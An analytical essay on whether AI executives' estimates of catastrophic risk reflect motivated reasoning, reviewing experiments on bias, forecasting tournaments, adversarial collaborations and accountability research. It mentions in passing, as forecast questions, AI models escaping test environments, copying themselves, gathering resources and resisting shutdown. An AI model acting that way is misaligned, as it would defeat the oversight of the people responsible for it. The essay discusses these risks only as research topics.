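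Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, used a neater design to separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. He asked people a factual question on a political subject, such as crime or immigration, and had them give the figure they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source that might or might not be reliable then told them that the true figure was higher or lower than their answer. Since each person considered the two messages equally likely to be true, neither should have affected their trust in the source. People nevertheless trusted the source more when the message suited their politics. Prior beliefs could not explain this, so Thaler attributes it to motivated reasoning.

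In principle, a researcher could try this on AI executives. Each would estimate how many times in a thousand attempts their company's next model will break a certain safety rule. A source that may be unreliable would then tell them that the true number is higher or lower than their estimate. Executives with no preference about the answer would trust both messages equally. If an executive found "lower" more believable, that would provide better evidence of motivated reasoning than interviews would.

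Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, instead used the order of events to test for bias. An unbiased person who learns two facts should reach the same conclusion whichever comes first. If learning which side they are on changes how people interpret what they learn afterwards, the order will affect their conclusions.

In their first study, people read about a proposed law and learned which party's supporters favoured it, either before or after seeing the arguments. The endorsements strongly affected people's views, but the order made no difference. Participants may have treated their own party's endorsement as evidence that the law was good, which would not necessarily be biased.

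In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a law. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the law than those assigned to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent.

These results partly conflict, since Thaler found politically motivated reasoning and Little and Nunnari's first study did not. But their second study agrees with Moore and colleagues' findings on hired agents. Little and Nunnari suggest that the people most prone to motivated reasoning may be those who argue for a living, such as politicians and activists, rather than ordinary voters. AI executives argue for their companies' plans in interviews, investor meetings and government hearings, and they,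 like the professional campaigners against them, had chosen a side before almost any of the evidence about today's models existed.

### Comparisons that could separate motive from belief

Without running experiments on executives, researchers could still compare people who have different amounts to gain, most obviously AI experts in companies and those in universities. Suppose company researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 8 percent on average and academics put it at 20 percent. The 12-point difference might exist because money influenced the company researchers' judgement, as critics would probably argue, or because people who already thought the risk was high never joined a company.

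Estimates from before anyone had a stake would help. If the people who later joined companies had already put the risk at 12 percent while they were academics, 8 points of the 12-point gap between them and the academics who stayed would have existed before they had any shares. Only the fall from 12 to 8 percent could be an effect of joining, provided that the academics who stayed had not changed their minds over the same period.

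The remaining 4 points might still not be due to motivated reasoning. Someone who joins an AI company gains shares, but also sees unpublished safety work and hears from new colleagues. To isolate the effect of money, a researcher could compare employees who do the same job and see the same information but joined a few months apart, before and after a large rise in the company's value. If those with much more to gain gave lower estimates of the risk, neither inside knowledge nor earlier opinions would easily explain the difference.

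People who leave AI companies are another useful group, but simply comparing them with those who stay would mislead, because worried employees are more likely to resign. The timing of changes in their estimates of the risk would be more informative. An employee whose estimate rises in the months before resigning is probably leaving because of the risk. If the estimate rises only after the person has sold their shares, that suggests owning the shares had kept it low. But people who leave also need to justify the decision to themselves, so they may come to exaggerate the danger. They may also be free to say in public what they had long believed in private.

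All of these comparisons require private estimates, given at known dates in answer to the same question. Public statements are a poor substitute. Amodei gave the same range, 10 to 25 percent, in 2023 and in June 2026. A critic could call that suspicious, given how much the technology had changed, and a defender could say that his growing wealth had not lowered his estimate. He had already co-founded Anthropic by 2023, so neither estimate shows what he would have thought without a stake in the company.

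Altman did write about the threat to humanity before he had a company to defend, in his 2015 blog post. He did not mention extinction to Congress in 2023. His opinion might have changed, but he might equally have thought it unwise to raise extinction with politicians.

Comparing famous people's estimates doesn't settle the matter either. Häggström and Yampolskiy have no AI company and are gloomier than Amodei, as we would expect if AI leaders were biased. But Carlsmith and Hubinger both work at Anthropic and put the risk in double digits, and LeCun was unworried while running a company that competes with the firms whose warnings he rejects. Journalists also tend to quote people with striking opinions, so the best-known estimates may not be typical.

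### What researchers say about their own field

For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists about technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. About half worked on AI and the rest on biotechnology. They came from companies, universities and civil society, and more than a third were at the top of their fields.

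Many interviewees attributed their fields' behaviour to incentives, especially economic ones. Several said that technical work pays best, so the best problem-solvers choose it over work on governing the technology. One described technically skilled people who took an interest in policy, went to Washington, and then returned to research in California for the salary. An AI expert saw a tension between giving control to the people who understand the technology and putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop".

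Researchers were attracted by the work as well as the money. Nathan and Hyams describe an "engineering mindset", a strong curiosity about how things work that can crowd out interest in rules and consequences. One interviewee thought researchers enjoyed discovery so much that they would find a reason to continue any line of work, however dangerous. A senior AI researcher said he would prefer not to think about policy, because he found it boring and distressing. Someone who avoids a subject may never weigh the evidence, which is a different problem from misreading it. Such avoidance would also affect academics, who have no shares but may love the work just as much.

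The interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions. They said that their colleagues took little interest in the dangers, then discussed those dangers in detail themselves. This looks much like the bias blind spot, but Nathan and Hyams offer two other explanations, though they warn against generalising from either. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to each other, or the people who agreed to an interview may really have been unusual.

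Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. Nathan and Hyams also did not measure anyone's estimate of the risk or compare people by what they stood to gain. Their study is most useful for showing that people in these fields find it believable that judgement is distorted, at least among their colleagues.

The experiments give the stronger reason to believe that AI leaders' judgement is distorted. People who represented a stranger for less than an hour, for a few dollars, came to see the facts partly in the stranger's favour. It would be surprising if AI leaders, who have represented their own companies for years, were entirely unaffected. But the experiments do not measure how large the effect is in AI leaders. If it lowered a leader's estimate of catastrophic risk from 12 percent to 10, honest disagreement about how AI works would matter far more. A drop from 40 percent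 to 10, however, could be the main reason that a company is still building.

### Scored forecasts

Forecasts can be used to assess AI leaders' judgement without knowing their motives, because they can be checked against later events. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what had happened since, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Mostly, only company leaders overestimated progress, and only slightly.

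Some forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed 100 billion by July.

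Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. He predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. By September it had solved 94 percent.

This record counts against the view that a financial stake ruins a person's judgement. Company leaders predicted AI progress more accurately than people with much less to gain, even though the leaders had the strongest reason to talk it up, since investors pay for it. Many people dismissed their predictions as hype, but anyone who ignored the leaders because of their interests would have been badly wrong about the speed of AI development.

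But the leaders' success has other possible explanations. They had seen models that the public had not. They also control some of what they were predicting, because a company that spends more on training makes progress faster. And their interest happened to favour the prediction that turned out to be right. Nearly everything went faster than expected over those 18 months, so anybody with a habit of optimism would have predicted well, whether or not they had weighed the evidence fairly. The same habit would have looked like a bias if progress had been slow.

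The leaders' errors were also in the direction their interests would predict. Todd suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in six to eighteen. Being off by a factor of three is a small error when others are wrong by decades, but it could matter a great deal to a company deciding whether its safety work will be ready in time.

AI leaders' accurate predictions of progress do not show that they are right about danger. A leader could correctly predict when a model will be able to help design a virus and still be wrong about whether the company's safeguards will stop people from using it for that. The incentives also differ, because exaggerating how fast AI is improving can bring in investment, whereas a high estimate of the danger gives regulators a reason to step in and the company a reason to stop. The leaders' good record on speed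 makes it more urgent to find out whether they have underestimated the danger, because fast progress leaves less time to do so.

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but AI leaders could forecast smaller dangers. Before a release, a chief executive might publish the probability of twenty different incidents over the following year, such as a model escaping from a test environment or helping with a serious cyberattack. If the executive gives each a 5 percent chance, one incident should occur on average. The chance of five or more would be about 1 in 400 if the incidents were independent and the figures were right, so five would be strong evidence that the executive had underestimated the risks.

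If an executive forecast revenue and technical progress accurately but kept underestimating the incidents that would have given the company a reason to stop, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning. Overconfidence alone would not prove it, since some people are overconfident about everything.

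## Whether argument changes minds about AI risk

Scored forecasts can reveal that a leader misjudged the danger only after something has gone wrong. Argument could correct the mistake earlier, and several teams have tested whether people who argue about AI risk change their estimates of it. The teams recruited forecasters, researchers and members of the public rather than AI leaders. Some participants also had advantages that people in public debates about AI usually lack, including months for discussion, informed opponents and a precisely worded question.

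### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explained, the organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce estimates that both groups could accept.

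Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and their reasons with teammates, and each team wrote up its main arguments. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Long-range forecasts, some reaching to 2100, could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded the people who best predicted what the other participants would say. This gave people a reason to study their opponents' views, but a good score on these questions reflected knowledge of other participants' opinions rather than of AI.

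The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12 percent for experts and 2.13 percent for superforecasters.

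The discussion did little to close these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months.

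The two groups disagreed about the risk of extinction even when they assumed that very capable AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply, or would transform the economy just as much. Superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent. Experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, six times the superforecasters' new estimate.

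The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. If two people already favour the same precautions, an argument's failure to close a large gap between their probabilities may therefore matter less than it seems.

The tournament was not an ideal test of argument. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation, but perhaps never in a comment thread. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If people argued badly, their failure to persuade each other is weak evidence of what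 good argument could do.

### Eight weeks with an opponent

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their views. *Risk Analysis* published the research in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

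The researchers chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom the researchers expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested many of the concerned participants.

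The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read essays by Karnofsky, and most of them attended sessions where they could question specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran most of the calls and intervened online when an exchange became hostile.

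Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
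| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates moved in no clear direction. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. The group's median rose while its mean fell.

The concerned group looks more persuadable, since six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had lowered theirs because governments and the public were responding to AI more seriously than they had expected. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because of a shift in public opinion that had led to "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was presumably the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, in which case the AI leaders' warning helped reassure someone who was already worried.

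One of the other three had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing what the study defined as a catastrophe, and the third gave no reason. So at most a few of the six changed their estimates because of something an opponent had told them.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main obstacle. When they asked participants for the best arguments on each side, the two groups gave similar lists. Both knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make advanced AI safe. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity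 to survive.

### What evidence would have moved them

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. They and the researchers proposed about 250. For the most promising, each participant estimated the probability of a yes answer and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes.

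One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an independent group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned group would become less worried if it did not. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

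The small figure is consistent with the sceptics being open-minded. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can therefore expect at most a one in ten chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, because a one in ten chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes 0.1 percent to the average. Open-minded sceptics would therefore expect to learn little that changed their minds, even though they could change them a great deal if they turned out to be wrong.

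The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about research on keeping AI under human control. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems that tried to seize power. They had little faith in theoretical arguments with many steps but said real demonstrations of danger would shift their views.

People can interpret the same demonstration differently, though. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might assume it had met the definition of resistance only on a technicality. Amodei and LeCun, for instance, drew opposite lessons from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

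The groups' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. For the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, such as AI halving the human population, the sceptics put the risk at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

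### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the results. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had thought this 8.6 percent likely, and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across the four questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent.

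Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the speed of AI progress should now lean towards the experts. It is less clear how far, because all four results reflect the same surprise and so are much weaker evidence than four independent tests. If we count them as one result, it was about two and a half times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which would raise that person's trust in the experts from 50 percent to about 72 percent.

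The results provide much less evidence about danger. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. More accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than less accurate ones. The institute can check another set of forecasts in 2030.

No published follow-up appears to have asked the same superforecasters the same risk questions, so it is unclear whether they became more worried about extinction after underestimating AI. The nearest substitute is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute started in 2025 to question AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly.

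Panel members changed their minds about how important AI would be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On the scale they used, credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also expected AI to outperform most professionals at desk work in 2047, three years earlier than the experts did.

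AI could have a bigger impact without being more harmful. About 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58 percent of the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent if AI progress was slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it was rapid. Both are below the 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming either pace of progress. The lower figures do not show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups differ. In the tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, who have long been concerned about AI.

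The panel's superforecasters thought it 70 percent likely that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the experts thought it 62 percent likely. So a superforecaster who doubts that AI will end humanity may still expect it to cause a smaller disaster.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts also implied much slower progress than AI leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI did so in 2026.

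### Short arguments and first encounters

Most people encounter the case for AI risk in a few paragraphs or a talk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away much of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again.

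In the first poll, the researchers listed counterarguments below each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve kept them the same. In the main poll of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. The average rose by only about 1.3 percent. Each argument in the first poll ended with the counterarguments and included no replies to them, so the results don't show that the case for AI risk stops persuading people once they hear the other side.

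These answers also may not mean much. Participants rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven. One person found an argument for AI risk fairly compelling but cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from a set of ranges than when they typed a number. A reader of the tournament's announcement pointed out that, in a related survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. A shift of a point or two after reading an argument is tiny in comparison.

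A longer exchange in person had a clearer effect, but mainly on newcomers. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unchecked rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

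Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved. Ten experts are too few to prove much, people who choose to attend a talk on human extinction are unusual, and Soares was helping to measure his own persuasiveness. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if an argument changes minds mainly the first time people hear it, and AI leaders heard this one long ago.

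*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried, which gives some hope that learning more would raise concern even among specialists. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, and that would produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind.

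### What the two sides disagree about

If people disagreed about AI risk because they valued different things, better evidence could not bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used language models to break down guests' statements about AI into conclusions and supporting claims. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified the claims at the root of the conflict in about 7,500 contradictory pairs.

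About 40 percent of these root disagreements concerned what causes what, 26 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent present facts, and only 11 percent values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one.

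These results are encouraging for people who think argument can change minds, because researchers can test at least some claims about causes and can eventually compare the forecasts with events. But Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons speakers gave, not why they gave them. Someone whose shares in an AI company had made them too optimistic would also talk about causes and forecasts, because mentioning the value of the shares would persuade nobody. We would therefore expect these results from either honest disagreement or motivated reasoning.

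### Why people moved so little

Karger and colleagues suspect that the tournament's participants looked for evidence for what they already thought, especially on long-range questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

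This suspicion falls mainly on people who fear AI. A reader of the adversarial collaboration's summary suggested that AI safety researchers have a motive, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 or 3. But there are innocent explanations too. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should forecast that the next few years will be fairly ordinary and a later period frightening. People whose friends share their fears will naturally overestimate how common those fears are.

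The participants' starting points could explain much of the result without any bias. A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999, so the two groups' odds differed by a factor of 333. Evidence three times as likely if catastrophe was coming as if it was not would raise a sceptic's estimate only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. A sceptic would need five or six independent pieces of such evidence to reach 25 percent, and would not find that many in eight weeks of discussing mostly familiar arguments.

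No one could check the disputed forecasts before the study ended. Forecasters do seem to have changed their views when outcomes became known. The panel's superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months, during a period of rapid progress, although this would have been easier to concede than a claim about extinction.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have not converted many participants either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars who had taken part in one said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Participants rarely abandoned their original theories, though many came away with a more nuanced view of the problem.

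Different starting points and the lack of early answers can explain most of what happened in the AI debates. Motivated resistance may also have contributed, but these studies can't show how much because nobody varied what the participants stood to gain.

### Prominent people who changed their minds

Two of the best-known changes of mind about AI risk came after new models appeared. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio has traced his alarm to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Both men had worked on AI for decades and could have met the arguments about its dangers much earlier. But two cases prove little, because researchers who saw the same models and stayed calm did not make the news.

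In September 2026, Amodei changed his plans and called for the industry to slow down, but he did not announce a change in his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Anyone who judged his openness to persuasion only by that estimate would have missed the change in his plans.

His range of 10 to 25 percent would also have placed him among the concerned participants in the 2023 study, which brought together people who thought catastrophe very unlikely and people who thought it a serious possibility. Many AI leaders already say catastrophe is a serious possibility. Their critics mostly want to persuade them that a risk of this size is a reason to stop, or that rivals might agree to stop too. None of these experiments tested whether argument can change decisions such as whether to stop.

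One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were much too high. People who agree on the risk can also disagree about whether to build. To learn whether argument could persuade AI leaders, researchers would need to recruit people who already think the risk is serious and who stand to gain from building AI. They would then have these people debate whether their rivals would really go ahead, and see whether they decide to build.

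## Whether accountability and structured procedures reduce self-serving judgement

Besides using debate, a company can test its leaders' reasoning by requiring them to justify their decisions to someone or to follow a fixed procedure before they decide. Psychologists and economists have tried both on students, online volunteers and a few professionals. Having to justify decisions helps less often than one might expect, and it sometimes makes people more defensive.

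### When having to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgements to others. They concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people must learn that they will be accountable, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience must have a legitimate reason to ask and know the subject reasonably well. It must also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their answer than about what the answer was.

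Timing matters because people who have no opinion yet can prepare for questions by looking for the flaws in each possible answer, while people who have already announced an opinion prepare by collecting reasons why it was right. The audience's views matter because agreeing with a known audience takes less effort than thinking. People who don't know the audience's views can't predict its objections, so they have to consider several.

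People who think an audience has no right to question them may resent being questioned and do the minimum. A poorly informed audience may accept an answer that merely sounds good. If the audience cares only that a product ships on time, nobody has much reason to look for faults in it. Philip Tetlock, one of the two reviewers, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

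*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment with 325 people that tested the conditions about timing and the audience's views. Participants gave their opinions on capital punishment, affirmative action, a nuclear weapons freeze and tuition fees at the University of California. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to defend their opinions to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and the other half did so afterwards.

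The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A one-sided answer scored 1, and an answer that recognised conflicting considerations and connected them scored 5. The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers indicating more liberal opinions.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
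| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

People who wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion, and who knew nothing about their audience, thought in the most complex way. Those who knew their audience's politics shifted their opinions towards the audience's views. Among people who had already stated an opinion, those who were accountable had simpler and more one-sided thoughts than those who answered to nobody.

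Participants in both groups of the experiment knew from the start that they would have to defend their views. So even early warning that they will have to justify themselves may not help people who have already taken a position, as most AI leaders did years ago.

Complex thinking can still be inaccurate, although Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which accountability reduced overconfidence and made people more willing to revise a first impression. Tuition was the only one of the four issues on which the students had money at stake, and the only one on which the unknown audience did not produce a statistically significant increase in complexity. One issue is weak evidence, but accountability may work less well when people want a particular answer.

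Studies closer to business life suggest that accountability can encourage self-serving judgement. In an older experiment that Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision makers put the most extra resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

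### Accountability and self-interest

People tend to think better of a wrongdoer whose wrongdoing has benefited them. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tried to remove this bias in five experiments, first by teaching people about it and then by making them justify their judgements.

In the first experiment, 688 people typed out tongue twisters. The researchers told each of them that their error rate was 23.4 percent, about twice that of another participant. A "decider" then divided a £1 penalty between the two. In one version, the decider fairly took 75p from the person with more mistakes and 25p from the more accurate typist. In the other version, the decider unfairly reversed these amounts. The decider and the other participant were both fictitious.

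Participants rated the decider's moral character from 1 to 7. They gave the unfair decider who had favoured them 4.35 on average, and the fair one 3.88. Another group first read a short explanation of the bias, with advice to judge people by norms such as fairness. Their ratings averaged 4.06 for the unfair decider and 4.32 for the fair one, not a significant difference.

The teaching stopped people from preferring the decider who had cheated in their favour, but it did not clearly make them prefer the honest one. Lu and colleagues count this as eliminating the bias. That seems generous, because an impartial judge would presumably rate a fair person clearly above an unfair one.

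Three further experiments, with 2,239 people in total, tested accountability. In the first, 967 people did the typing task, and half knew from the outset that they would have to justify their judgements. In the second, 644 people read stories about wrongdoing, such as a member of parliament taking bribes, in which the wrongdoing either did or did not benefit the reader. Half expected an experimenter to interview them about their reasons and record the conversation. People who stood to benefit rated the wrongdoer at 3.10, compared with 2.73 among those who didn't, and expecting an interview did not reduce the difference.

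In the third experiment, all 628 participants expected an interview, and the researchers told half of them to justify their judgements by standards such as justice. This instruction did not reduce the bias either. But the experiment had no unaccountable group for comparison, so the direct evidence that accountability did not reduce the bias comes from the other two experiments, with 1,611 people.

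The last experiment, with 641 participants, combined the remedies. Some participants received the same teaching as in the first experiment. Some expected to explain how they had reached their judgement (process accountability), and others expected to defend its accuracy (outcome accountability). None of these reduced the bias, alone or together, although teaching had reduced it in the first experiment. Lu and colleagues suspect the results differed because the first experiment included a fair decider for comparison, while every character in the later stories had done something wrong.

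These results suggest that Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are not sufficient to remove the bias. Participants still showed it even though they knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves, had no obvious way to tell what the experimenter wanted to hear, and had to give their reasons.

But the pressure was weak, because participants were anonymous online workers who faced no outside scrutiny and no consequences if their reasons were poor. In the experiment with 644 people, those told about an interview rated their expectation of having to explain themselves at 5.50 out of 7, not much higher than the 4.61 among those told nothing about one. Participants also had only 50p at stake in the typing task and nothing in the stories. Lu and colleagues therefore call for tests with real reputations at risk.

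Accountability might reduce errors caused by self-interest less than it reduces other errors. People who rely on a first impression are thinking too little, and expecting questions makes them think more. But people who want a particular answer can use the extra thought to defend it. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers do cite research in which accountability checked people's tendency to see themselves too favourably. Still, a company should not assume that accountability will make a self-interested executive's judgement fairer.

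### The lawsuit experiments

A different procedure has done better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each then predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading those pages, and earned a reward for coming close.

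The pairs had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The money converted into points towards the students' course grades, so deadlock hurt both students.

In 26 of the pairs, the students read the case and negotiated. The motorcyclist's side predicted an award $21,783 higher, on average, than the driver's side did, and nine of these pairs (35 percent) failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers told the students that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list theirs. In this group, the average gap between the predictions was $4,676, only one pair (4 percent) failed to settle, and average legal costs were half as high.

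Earlier experiments with the same case help to explain the result. When students learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence, they showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. Other researchers replicated the difference between early and late roles in 2019. The design is based on the idea that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

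In another of the earlier experiments, the researchers warned students about the bias without asking them to do anything about it. The warning affected neither their predictions nor the number of settlements. Students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune, which is consistent with the bias blind spot.

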